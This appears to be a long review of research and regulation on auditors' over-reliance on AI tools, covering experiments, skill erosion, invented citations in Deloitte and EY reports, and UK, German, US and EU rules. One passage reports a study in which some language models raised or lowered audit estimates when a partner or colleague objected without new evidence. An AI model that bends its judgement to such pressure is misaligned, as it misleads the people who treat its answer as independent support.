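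Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A simplified example with penalties instead of pay shows why. Suppose a careful review always finds an error but takes effort the auditor values at $10, and the auditor's only reason to do one is a penalty for approving a wrong output. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a $100 penalty is enough. If 0.1% are wrong, the penalty has to be $10,000, or $100,000 if only one in ten missed errors is ever discovered.

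### Sophisticated tools and the partner's wishes

Firms often advertise their tools' sophistication to staff who are reluctant to use them. Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, tested whether describing a tool as sophisticated affects how auditors judge evidence. They recruited 84 external auditors through one researcher's professional network and gave them a case about goodwill, which is the amount a company paid for a business above the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts. The company must write the goodwill down if the business later loses enough value.

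Management claimed that the business was still worth enough to avoid a write-down. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistent assumptions in the case materials, which implied that management's valuation was too high. The auditors had to make a preliminary judgement of whether the valuation was reasonable.

Two other details varied. Some auditors read that their analytic tool was more sophisticated than others on the market, and some that it was less sophisticated. Each auditor also read that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough.

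Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports that when the audit partner wanted less scepticism, auditors with a supposedly sophisticated tool gave too much weight to evidence for the partner's preferred conclusion, while those with a supposedly inferior tool did not. When the partner was worried about too little scepticism, the tool's reputation made no difference.

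The researchers attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's opinion of something unrelated. Here, a more sophisticated tool seems to have led auditors to expect more credit from the partner for reaching the conclusion the client wanted. An auditor may accept weak evidence because an impressive tool makes the decision easier to defend, even without believing that the tool is less likely to be wrong. Better information about the tool's accuracy might not change this.

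The experiment is limited evidence of over-reliance on AI because it concerned data analytics in general and measured how auditors weighed evidence about management's valuation, not whether they followed a wrong answer from the tool. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only 21 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers could therefore have missed a smaller effect of the tool's reputation under the more sceptical partner.

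Other research suggests that a supervisor's concern changes auditors' judgement even without a tool. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which novice auditors assessed a higher risk of misstatement when their supervisor had called the team insufficiently sensitive to evidence than when the supervisor had called it overly sensitive. In another experiment, a partner's instruction led staff to approve a higher balance for a materially misstated account, but a peer's advice had no significant effect.

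A partner's wishes may affect the AI's output too. Wang had nine language models estimate balances for a fictional manufacturer on behalf of an audit senior. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for doubtful debts but the documents supported $1.4 million. A partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief then objected to the model's estimate without offering new evidence. No model lowered its estimate significantly when the client wanted a lower figure. Some raised their estimates when the partner or colleague called them too low, and two models also lowered theirs when the partner wanted a lower figure.

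A partner could push a model towards a preferred figure, and someone who saw only the final answer might mistake that answer for independent support for the figure. A firm can guard against this by keeping the model's first estimate and the messages that followed. Wang tested mild objections on one kind of task, and stronger pressure might have larger effects.

### Other evidence on auditors

In *Automation Bias and the “Goldilocks Effect” in Auditing Blockchain*, Campbell, Ramamoorti and Calderon (2023) surveyed members of the American accountancy body AICPA about evidence from a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. They concluded that most respondents leaned towards relying on this evidence too much. A record that nobody has altered can still describe a sale that never happened, so trusting it because the technology is secure would be a mistake. The survey asked about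 hypothetical evidence, and about blockchain rather than AI, so its findings may not apply to how auditors treat AI outputs in practice.

Interview evidence is more reassuring. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025) interviewed 14 people, nearly all of them at audit firms. The researchers reported that firms generally kept AI tools optional, limited them to narrow tasks and combined them with manual checks. However, half the interviewees were audit partners, who have reason to describe their firms' controls favourably, and the researchers didn't observe anyone reviewing an AI output.

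Older studies of software that guides people through a task suggest that beginners are most at risk of relying on it too much. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite a 2011 experiment by Seow in which novices who had to explore on their own found more control weaknesses than those who relied on the system. The weaknesses missed by the second group resemble omission errors in auditing, since these novices seem to have looked mainly where the software directed them. In research on tax work, novices also made worse decisions in response to the software's prompts, while experienced users did not overreact to them.

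Auditors can over-rely on people for similar reasons. Commerford and Holman note that auditors sometimes fail to test the data and assumptions behind a human valuation specialist's estimate. To test whether AI makes this worse, an experiment would need to give some auditors a flawed estimate from an AI system and others the same estimate from a person. The loan-loss experiments compared AI with human sources, but the evidence they used was probably sound, so they don't show which group of auditors would have caught a mistake.

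### Teachers who let an AI's mistake stand

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one part was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

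The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far these were from the fair mark on average. If nobody had changed the original mark, the average distance would have been 3.

| Original mark | Supposedly from a colleague | Supposedly from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought the marks came from an AI system than when they thought they came from a colleague. The published increase of 22% is based on an effect of 0.30 points, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the difference between the AI and the colleague was small and could easily be due to chance.

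The table also shows that teachers left much of the error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it. Labelling the source as AI made this worse in one case, but most of the problem was a general reluctance to change an existing mark.

Whether this applies to auditors depends partly on the direction of the error. A harsh mark resembles a tool recommending too large a write-down, and a lenient one resembles a tool accepting a misstated figure. Auditors worry most about accepting misstatements, and the experiment found no additional deference to AI when marks were lenient. But that estimate was imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

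The researchers think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks. This explanation requires teachers to have rated the harsh AI system's ability above the harsh colleague's, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that they rated the human grader higher in both cases. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choices.

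The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. Audit teams have many young graduates who are comfortable with software, so they could be similarly vulnerable. But Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between groups of teachers may be due to chance.

Like auditors reviewing a file, the teachers were professionals checking finished work with the evidence in front of them. But they had no client, deadline or reviewer, and a mistake would not have harmed a real student, so auditors have stronger reasons to be careful. However, auditors seldom have a list that marks each part of an answer right or wrong, and their firm has usually approved the tool. The teachers' results therefore can't be used to estimate how often auditors would miss an error.

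*Trusting the Tool (2026)* cites a systematic review of software that helps doctors make decisions. The review found that wrong advice led to commission errors, which depended partly on how the software presented its advice and how much effort it took to verify. Auditors often need more effort to verify an output than the teachers did, because much audit evidence is spread across contracts, bank records and emails.

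The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025. It also notes that independent researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice. Experiments like the one with teachers can show that people overlook errors, but a firm would need its own records to find out how often its auditors overlook them.

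### Invented references in a Deloitte report

A consulting report by Deloitte in Australia shows that errors can pass a large firm's review when the work looks competent. According to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, the report, written for the Australian government, cited studies and publications that did not exist, falsely quoted a judge, and included a made-up reference to a court decision. An expert in welfare law noticed the errors, and Deloitte published a corrected version disclosing that it had used a generative language model for at least part of the work.

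The work was a consulting project, not an audit of financial statements, although the government called it an "independent assurance review". It therefore isn't evidence that AI has caused Deloitte to approve false accounts. The government said that the main substance of the review had not changed, but a reader who used the cited studies to judge its argument would have relied on studies that did not exist.

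Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can search for the title. But references are also a strong sign of competence to readers, since most people assume that a writer who cites a court decision has read it. Public information doesn't show whether Deloitte's staff checked none of the references or only some.

EY had a similar problem with a report on the cybersecurity of loyalty programmes, which was not an audit either. According to it-daily, EY withdrew the report after GPTZero, an AI-text detection company, found that more than 70% of the citations were wrong or invented. In both cases an outsider found the errors in a published report. Outsiders can't normally see an auditor's working papers, so similar mistakes in an audit file could go unnoticed for much longer.

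### Deciding before seeing the output

According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a version for accountants. The accountant first records an estimate, then sees the AI output with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and writes down a conclusion. They have not tested whether it improves accountants' judgement.

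The order in which auditors look at the evidence matters most when the AI output would otherwise seem to confirm the client's figure. Suppose customers' payment records support a provision of $6 million for unpaid debts, but the client has recorded $3 million and the AI tool estimates $3.5 million. An auditor who starts from the payment records might estimate $5.5 million and ask why the tool's figure is so much lower. One who starts from the client's figure might estimate $3.2 million and take the tool's figure as support for it. Where possible, auditors should make their first estimate before seeing either figure.

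Deciding first can also make things worse. Huang and colleagues warn that an accountant can become anchored to a mistaken first estimate and defend it against a correct AI output. They add that when checks are compulsory, people may fill in the required boxes without thinking. Deciding first also doesn't suit every output. An auditor can't judge 100,000 journal entries before seeing which ones the tool has flagged, and reading a whole contract before its summary saves no time.

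Before reading an AI's flags or summary, auditors could instead write down what they expect to find. For example, an auditor who knows that the client has a new finance director would note weak controls as a possible risk, and could then easily see if the AI's list of risks left it out. This takes a few minutes and helps auditors catch omission errors, which people are unlikely to find by rereading the output.

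### Error rates and explanations

Performance records can correct a tool's misleading reputation, but a single error rate can encourage auditors to over-rely on the tool where it is weakest. Suppose a tool extracts terms from 1,000 leases and is right for 98% of the 900 standard ones and 78% of the 100 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 96%. An auditor who knows only that figure would expect about four errors among the unusual leases, but there are 22. Firms should report error rates separately for different kinds of document and for the outputs that auditors are most likely to accept without checking.

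General warnings are probably less useful. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the experiment with teachers, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to learn how and when their judgement is likely to fail, and to practise challenging AI. Her team is developing such training, but the experiment didn't test any.

Explanations help when they make an output easier to check than to work out alone. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found less over-reliance in such cases, and other research in which explanations increased it. A tool that reports a lease's break date can quote the clause that sets it, and an auditor can compare the two in seconds. A paragraph on why a bad-debt provision is adequate may persuade the auditor without making the provision any easier to check.

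Even when an AI links to the right page, auditors still need to check the figure. Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. Their search ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. But the right page may show last year's number beside this year's, or state amounts in millions that the AI has read as thousands. A link to the exact table cell, with its row and column headings, would leave less room for error than a link to the page.

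### Supervisors and practice with planted errors

In the goodwill experiment, the tool's reputation did not sway auditors when the partner was concerned about too little scepticism. A partner can easily express that concern, but a general call for scepticism may also lead auditors to reject correct outputs or propose adjustments that the evidence doesn't support. A more specific request, such as asking what evidence would show that the AI's estimate is too low, gives them something to look for. Accounting Today reports that the researchers advised firms to be careful how they promote their tools, and to train auditors to recognise which features of a tool are relevant to their judgement.

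The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions periodic tests and "reliance drills", in which an organisation monitors whether its staff depend on AI too much. An audit firm could run drills on completed files by inserting errors into AI outputs and asking auditors to review them. This would also give auditors practice with errors they rarely meet when a tool is accurate. The drills should include correct outputs too, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

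A single drill gives only a rough estimate of one auditor's detection rate. An auditor who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 48% to 85%. Pooling results across many auditors would give a firm a more useful estimate and show which kinds of error auditors miss. Auditors who know they are in a drill will probably check more carefully than usual, so the firm should expect them to miss more errors in ordinary work.

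## How routine use of automated tools affects effort and skill

An auditor who knows how to value a bank's loans has a good chance of noticing when an AI system values them badly. Auditors learn much of this early in their careers by doing routine work that software increasingly does for them. Regular use of a tool may therefore make auditors worse at checking its output, and may also change how much effort they put into the rest of the audit.

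### The theory of technology dominance

In the 1980s the large accounting firms promoted expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning, to cut labour costs and share scarce expertise. About a decade later the firms had almost entirely abandoned them. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict when such systems help or harm their users. The table paraphrases the theory's eight propositions as restated in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022).

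| Subject | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Reliance | Among people with low to moderate experience, the more experienced rely less on a decision aid |
| Reliance | People rely more on an aid when the task is more complex |
| Reliance | On complex tasks, experienced people rely more on an aid they know well |
| Reliance | On complex tasks, experienced people rely more on an aid whose method resembles their own |
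| Short-term effects | When the aid's expertise doesn't match the user's, less expert users run a greater risk of poor decisions |
| Short-term effects | When the two match, relying on the aid improves decisions |
| Long-term effects | Continued use of an aid erodes auditors' skills in the area it covers |
| Long-term effects | Widespread, prolonged use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole field |

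Novices are at greater risk partly because an aid's output depends on what its user enters. Suppose an auditor using a program to assess whether a company can survive another year has to enter how likely the bank is to renew a loan. A junior auditor may take a friendly letter from the bank as a commitment, while an experienced one would notice that the bank has promised nothing. The junior also knows too little to see that the program's reassuring result is unreasonable.

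Arnold and Sutton expected experts to make better decisions with an aid than without one if the aid worked as an "electronic colleague", exchanging information and views with a user who stays involved in the decision. But Sutton and colleagues argue that if a system lets experts step back, they will do so more and more, especially under time pressure, and that their knowledge will then fade until they are nearly as vulnerable as novices.

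The predictions about reliance fit the low weight auditors gave to an unfamiliar AI system in the loan-loss experiment. They can't explain why auditors gave more weight to a human specialist, because the theory assumes that a firm gives its staff a system and doesn't cover the choice between a system and a person.

The 2022 extension adds an account of how novices fail to learn, in which they concentrate on completing the software's steps, remember superficial features of the case and overestimate what they know. Much of the support for this account comes from research that found that people who look up answers online become more confident in their own knowledge. The effect could be weaker for auditors because they have training and reviewers who question their work.

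### Tests of the theory

Sutton and colleagues conclude that the theory has held up well, though two of the three researchers developed it themselves. Its predictions about novices have some experimental support in auditing. In Seow's experiment on control weaknesses, two groups of novices had a similar list of controls. The group using a restrictive system, which made them respond to each control in turn, missed more weaknesses than the group that could list strengths and weaknesses freely.

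The evidence for the prediction that experts benefit is more mixed. An aid for insolvency work reduced bias in the decisions of partners, directors and managers, but Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that recent results are more questionable, which they attribute to systems that don't involve the user enough. They may be right, but the prediction is very hard to disprove if researchers can attribute every failure to poor design afterwards.

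Evidence on long-term skill is thinner. In the most direct comparison in auditing, a 2008 study by Dowling and colleagues, audit seniors from several firms identified risk factors without software. Seniors whose firms used highly restrictive audit systems did significantly worse. But the seniors weren't randomly assigned to firms, and firms with restrictive systems may also recruit or train differently. The researchers also compared people at only one point in time, so they didn't observe anyone's skill declining.

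Other studies rely on what auditors say about themselves and each other. At one Big Four firm, juniors thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the firm's system made tasks so easy, while more experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could manage without it. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) liken working under this system's guidance to working on an assembly line. Junior auditors in Stensjö (2020), by contrast, admitted that they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

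Sutton and colleagues count both studies as evidence of deskilling, but the juniors in them had quite different attitudes. Those at the Big Four firm may have had an illusion of competence, in which people mistake the ability to use a tool for the ability to do the work. Stensjö's juniors knew they lacked understanding, so they at least had a reason to ask for help. Senior auditors in another interview study complained that newer staff knew less. The software could be the cause, but experienced people may say this about their juniors regardless of the tools involved.

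Researchers have measured loss of knowledge more directly in related occupations. In a 2008 experiment, management accountants who learned with a computerised knowledge system did better on interim projects than those who searched printed materials. Several weeks later, when neither group had access to these aids, those who had used the system remembered significantly less and performed worse. Sutton and colleagues also describe a finance department that used software for a specialised task for a few years and then withdrew it. The staff who had previously done the task could no longer do it unaided.

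Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, argue that organisations must let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation, and that the danger is losing essential expertise. In auditing, obsolete skills and essential expertise can be hard to separate. A junior who checks 200 invoices by hand practises a tedious skill that software can replace, but also learns what a normal invoice looks like.

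### What firms fear and how they respond

Seethamraju and Hecimovic did not explicitly observe any loss of competence in their interviews, but they did find concern about future deskilling. They attributed the lack of observed deskilling to how new AI was in auditing. Interviewees thought the danger was greatest for early-career auditors who rely heavily on the tools. Several also worried that juniors would lose interest in mundane tasks, become complacent and stop monitoring the tool properly.

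Firms were trying to prevent this by training juniors in technology, matching tools to their users' skills and choosing tools whose workings auditors could understand. One senior manager said the firm avoided processes that were "like huge black boxes" because they would not meet documentation standards. Managers who chose not to use an optional tool had to explain why. The firms treated these explanations as feedback on the tool, though managers might also feel some pressure to use it if they had to justify not doing so.

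Training in technology doesn't replace the experience juniors lose. Someone can become very good at querying a client's data and still not know which contract terms should worry an auditor. One Big Four partner thought the skills needed for repetitive work could safely become obsolete, because juniors were learning so many new technical ones. But the same partner also thought that if firms automate only small, routine parts of the audit, the AI has too little data to work well, and if they automate tasks that need judgement, auditors lose the experience of making those judgements.

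The firms' main safeguard is human review. Many current reviewers learned the work by doing it manually, but their successors may not have. A firm could therefore automate junior work for years without any visible fall in quality, and discover the loss of skill only when the juniors become managers. The interviewees' confidence also depended on the tools being narrow, but the agents that the largest firms now use leave juniors fewer steps to practise.

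The effect of these tools on effort and skill depends largely on how people use them. *Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement* (Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT served as a sparring partner in accounting and auditing, a role close to Arnold and Sutton's electronic colleague, but also that it encroached on human judgement. Auditors may skip their own reasoning if they ask a model for a conclusion instead of asking it to criticise reasoning they have already done.

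Users can also learn from software. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite research by Arnold and colleagues which found that systems could limit deskilling by showing explanations automatically and in a form suited to the user's knowledge. Showing them automatically matters because experts seldom open explanations themselves, according to another study they cite.

### Auditors who inherit a test

Auditors may also put less effort into following up the findings of a tool they did not help build. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, using audit data analytic tests, which check a client's figures with charts, statistics or other software. Auditors often design such a test for one client and hand it to a successor when they change jobs.

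NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners had to decide whether a company's sales figure was reasonable. A test showed that sales were largely consistent with the company's other financial data and with industry trends, but one set of data didn't fit, which was a red flag for possible fraud. In one scenario the participants had developed the test themselves, in another they had inherited it, and in a third they had inherited it with a detailed memo on how a colleague had developed it.

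Participants formed their own expectation of the company's sales and then decided whether the audit needed more work. Of those who had developed the test, 54% said it did, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own. Because they randomly assigned people to scenarios, inheriting the test must have caused most or all of such a large gap. The evidence that ownership explains the gap is more tentative, since it comes from a statistical analysis of how ownership varied with people's actions.

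Ignoring this red flag is closer to under-reliance than over-reliance, because the test gave a correct warning and the auditors neglected it. Algorithm aversion doesn't explain this neglect, since the groups differed in who had built the test, not in whether a person or a machine gave the advice. Telling these auditors to be more doubtful of software would not help, and might give them another reason to dismiss the warning.

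The memo is an alternative that takes little work, because the developer writes it only once. Among auditors who received it, 34% said that more work was needed. Li and colleagues conclude that the memo reduces the harm from inheriting a test, but on this measure it closed less than a third of the gap. With 173 participants, a difference of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment also raises the possibility that auditors who feel they own a test would pursue its false alarms more eagerly too, which would take extra time.

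Central teams build most of the large firms' AI tools, so nearly every auditor who uses one had no part in making it. This experiment doesn't show whether the effect is as strong for AI, but firms could let auditors help adapt a tool to each client. The garden centre's auditor, for example, would have a stake in the results after writing the extra test for sales in December and January.

### Generative AI and motivation

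Using AI for one task might also make auditors less careful in the next, even one done without AI. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters designed two experiments to test this. The paper is a proposal for a registered report, a study whose design other researchers review before anyone collects the data. The PCAOB (2024) and the journal *The Accounting Review* invited such proposals for a conference in June 2024.

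Self-determination theory holds that people are motivated from within when they feel in control of what they do, capable of doing it and connected to others. Generative AI could weaken all three feelings in auditors, and so reduce their motivation, by taking over some of their judgements, giving them less practice and replacing conversations with colleagues. Earlier research found that auditors who were more conscious of their interest in the work considered more of the relevant evidence and processed it more deeply.

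In the first experiment, junior auditors would examine estimates of loan losses. Some would do the work themselves, while others would watch a system like ChatGPT do most of it and then document the result. Both groups would spend the same total time and then answer questions about their motivation. Holmstrom and Peters predict that the AI group will have less intrinsic motivation.

More senior auditors would begin the second experiment with the same task, again with or without AI. Half of each group would then rank reasons for finding work interesting, which is meant to restore motivation, and the other half would rank something irrelevant. All of them would then assess a different bank's loan-loss allowance without AI. Some of the planted problems would be obvious, but auditors would find others only by connecting several pieces of information, such as a property's type and location. The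 researchers predict that earlier use of AI will make these judgements worse and that ranking reasons for finding work interesting will reduce this effect.

If the AI group does worse, a lack of practice could also explain it, because auditors who did the first task by hand will have just spent time thinking about loan losses. Holmstrom and Peters plan to keep the information in the two tasks separate. The prompt gives a further check, because if a short ranking exercise restores performance, lack of practice wouldn't explain why.

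They plan to recruit 120 auditors for each experiment and split those in the second into four groups. With 30 per group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the prompt's benefit only if it narrowed the gap between auditors with and without AI by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The proposal contains no data, and results don't seem to have been published, though they may exist as a working paper. Each session would last 30 to 45 minutes, which is long enough to detect a temporary loss of motivation but too short to show whether years of working with AI reduce an auditor's skill.

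## How standards, inspection and liability shape reliance

Two auditors who trust an AI tool equally may still rely on it differently, because they face different consequences for being wrong. Auditing standards limit what they can accept as evidence and specify what they must record. Inspectors can criticise the file, investors can sue, and clients can refuse an adjustment. These pressures vary between countries, so reliance could too, even if auditors everywhere had the same attitude to AI.

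### Rules on evidence and approval

Rules on evidence can raise or lower reliance. A duty to understand a tool should lower reliance on opaque ones, since an auditor who can't explain a figure may have to do the work another way. A firm's approval of a tool should raise reliance, because each audit team doesn't have to establish that the tool works. Approval can lead to over-reliance if staff treat approval for one use as a guarantee for every use.

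The international standards put much of the responsibility on the firm. International Standard on Quality Management 1 requires firms to set objectives for obtaining, maintaining and using technology appropriately, and the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes the UK version of this duty. International Standard on Auditing 220, which covers the quality of a single audit, lists automation bias among the biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. The international ethics code for accountants also covers automation bias. *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Godewatta, Phang and colleagues, 2025) cites the code's 2022 definition, which closely matches the usual one.

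Auditors must also document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what they did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions. An auditor who relies on an AI tool's output therefore needs to record why they accepted it, not just save the output.

The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published especially detailed guidance. Its first guidance on AI in audits, published in June 2025, added no new requirements and aimed to prevent excessive documentation. The FRC also accepted that how explainable a tool must be depends on its use (FRC, 2025). Its second guidance, published in March 2026, covers generative and agentic AI. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator.

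In the 2026 guidance, the FRC lets firms vary the amount of human review according to what they know about the tool. Lighter review may be appropriate if the tool has consistently done well in tests and staff know how to use it. If auditors write their own prompts, central tests are less informative and the output may need closer review. The FRC also suggests teaching staff about automation bias and how to avoid it. In an agentic system, an auditor with this bias might let the agents continue after a step that should have stopped them.

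An AI tool may examine every transaction but give weaker evidence about each one than a traditional test gives about the transactions it samples. The FRC allows this if the firm doesn't overstate how persuasive the results are and the audit as a whole still meets the standards.

The German chamber of public accountants, the Wirtschaftsprüferkammer (WPK), bases its advice on how complex and important the matter is. According to its *Questions and Answers on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Audit Firms* (2025), a suitable tool that rarely errs could provide sufficient evidence by itself on a simple matter. On complex matters that strongly affect the audit's result, auditors generally can't yet base a decision on AI output alone. They should at least check that the output makes professional sense and, if still unsure, use it only to test the plausibility of other results.

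WPK also limits what AI can replace. German professional rules require certain audit reviews, and consultations on difficult questions, to involve a person. An auditor may ask a language model for a second opinion, but the answer doesn't count as the required consultation.

German and British guidance differ on what the audit file should contain. Germany's WPK wants auditors to record who performed each procedure, the tool they used, the result, and the tool's established reliability. It suggests screenshots of prompts and answers but doesn't require auditors to be able to reproduce an answer. The UK's FRC doesn't expect teams to keep evidence of the firm's central tests in each audit file. The German approach could discourage auditors from using AI for small tasks, but it also gives them a reason to ask how reliable the tool is.

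WPK says that a firm's management must actively decide whether staff may use AI. It warns that if management ignores the subject, staff may turn to free and possibly unsuitable tools without permission. A strict rule could therefore shift some reliance on AI to tools the firm doesn't know about.

In the United States, the PCAOB sets the standards for audits of listed companies, and the AICPA sets those for audits of most private ones. The PCAOB's new quality control standard for audit firms, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, already plans to revamp both this standard and the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). He expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

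The AICPA issued a practice aid on AI in October 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the aid makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for understanding the tools, confirming that the firm has approved them and ensuring that staff use them correctly. This should lower careless reliance, because the partner can't simply defer to the firm's technology team. But partners may interpret "understanding" loosely if they have many tools to approve and little technical training.

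The table compares the main documents.

| | Is automation bias named? | What must auditors document? | Who approves a tool? | What is monitored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International standards | Yes | Procedures, results and reasons for conclusions | The firm, through its quality management system | The quality management system |
| UK: FRC guidance | Yes | Use of the tool and its effect on further work and conclusions; the firm keeps its tests centrally | The firm, for a particular use | Suggested: output quality, patterns of failure and effect on audit quality |
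| US: PCAOB standards and AICPA practice aid | PCAOB: a general duty to consider the auditor's own bias | PCAOB: procedures, evidence and conclusions | The firm; under the AICPA aid, the partner confirms approval | The firm's quality control system |
| Germany: WPK's answers | No, but WPK warns against blind trust | Who did what, with which tool, its reliability and the result | The firm's management | Authorised AI tools, within the firm's quality control system |
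| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Yes | Logs that the system produces | The provider, by showing that the system meets the Act's requirements | The system's operation, with human oversight |

The documents have different legal force, so the table can't show which country is strictest. The British guidance and German answers explain existing duties, whereas the AI Act is law. WPK's omission of the term "automation bias" matters little in practice, because German auditing standards largely adopt the international ones.

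### Whether the EU AI Act covers audit tools

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit law on over-reliance, but it seldom applies to audit tools. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. This should reduce over-reliance if overseers have the time and knowledge to judge the outputs.

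The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III doesn't include auditing financial statements. A tool that flags journal entries or estimates a provision would therefore normally fall outside Article 14. WPK's example of a high-risk system in an audit firm is software that screens job applicants.

An auditor may still encounter a high-risk system at a client. For instance, a bank's software for scoring individual borrowers is listed as high-risk, and its scores may feed into the loan-loss allowance. Article 14 would then cover the oversight of the bank's system but not of the tool the auditor uses to check the allowance.

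In May 2025, WPK read Article 4 of the Act as requiring firms to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, whatever the system's level of risk. The requirement could raise or lower reliance, depending on whether staff had trusted their tools too little or too much.

### Firms that did not measure their tools' effects

A firm's approval of a tool is useful to auditors only if the firm knows how well the tool works in practice. The FRC's 2025 review examined how the UK's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools and techniques, with or without AI. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, but none formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality after release.

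The firms mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets, which could encourage teams to use a tool on audits where it adds little.

A tool can pass its tests and still make audits worse. For example, it might catch 95% of unusual journal entries, but auditors might stop reading the contracts behind large sales because it has flagged nothing. The firm would have good test results and high usage figures, but it would not know about omission errors, the problems auditors missed because the tool didn't flag them.

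The review also found gaps in the approval process. Only two firms explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their approval documents, though others said they covered these in training. Some firms had never put certain older tools through the formal process. Most firms retested a tool only after a change, and typically relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when a change called for new tests. One firm required new tests at least every three years.

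KPMG's head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, called AI's effect on quality "a subjective matter" and said the firm carefully monitored the adoption of its tools, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). The effect is hard to measure. Some firms try new tools on lower-risk audits, so a simple comparison of audits with and without a tool could make the tool look better than it is. But a firm could randomly choose which teams receive a tool first, then have independent reviewers examine a sample of audits from both groups. Reviewers would disagree about some judgements, but missed contracts and untested balances are fairly objective.

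The review describes the firms' procedures in the second quarter of 2024, when the firms were using generative AI only for aids such as chatbots and were still planning how to adapt their approval processes to AI. The procedures may have improved since, but the FRC doesn't seem to have published a newer finding on whether the firms measure their tools' effects. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that the largest firms have become better at monitoring and correcting their quality management systems, though this hasn't always led to consistently good audits. A firm can make these improvements without knowing how a particular tool affects its audits.

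In July, the FRC (2026) announced that review and described its Audit and Technology Sandbox, which is meant to support innovation and help firms improve their systems. The announcement included no figures on how tools affect audits. In December, the FRC published two further papers on quality management (Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*).

The lack of measurement matters more because the UK is changing how it supervises audit firms. According to Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026), the FRC will rely more on firms' own quality management systems and carry out fewer formal inspections. The FRC planned to phase in this change from April 2026. If a firm doesn't know that a tool is making its auditors careless, a regulator that relies on the firm's system is also less likely to find out.

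### Inspection and the need to justify a decision

Inspectors judge an audit largely from its file, so auditors have reason to prefer evidence they can defend on paper. This should make them rely less on tools whose results they can't explain and more on tools that the firm has approved and that leave a clear record, even if another source would be more accurate.

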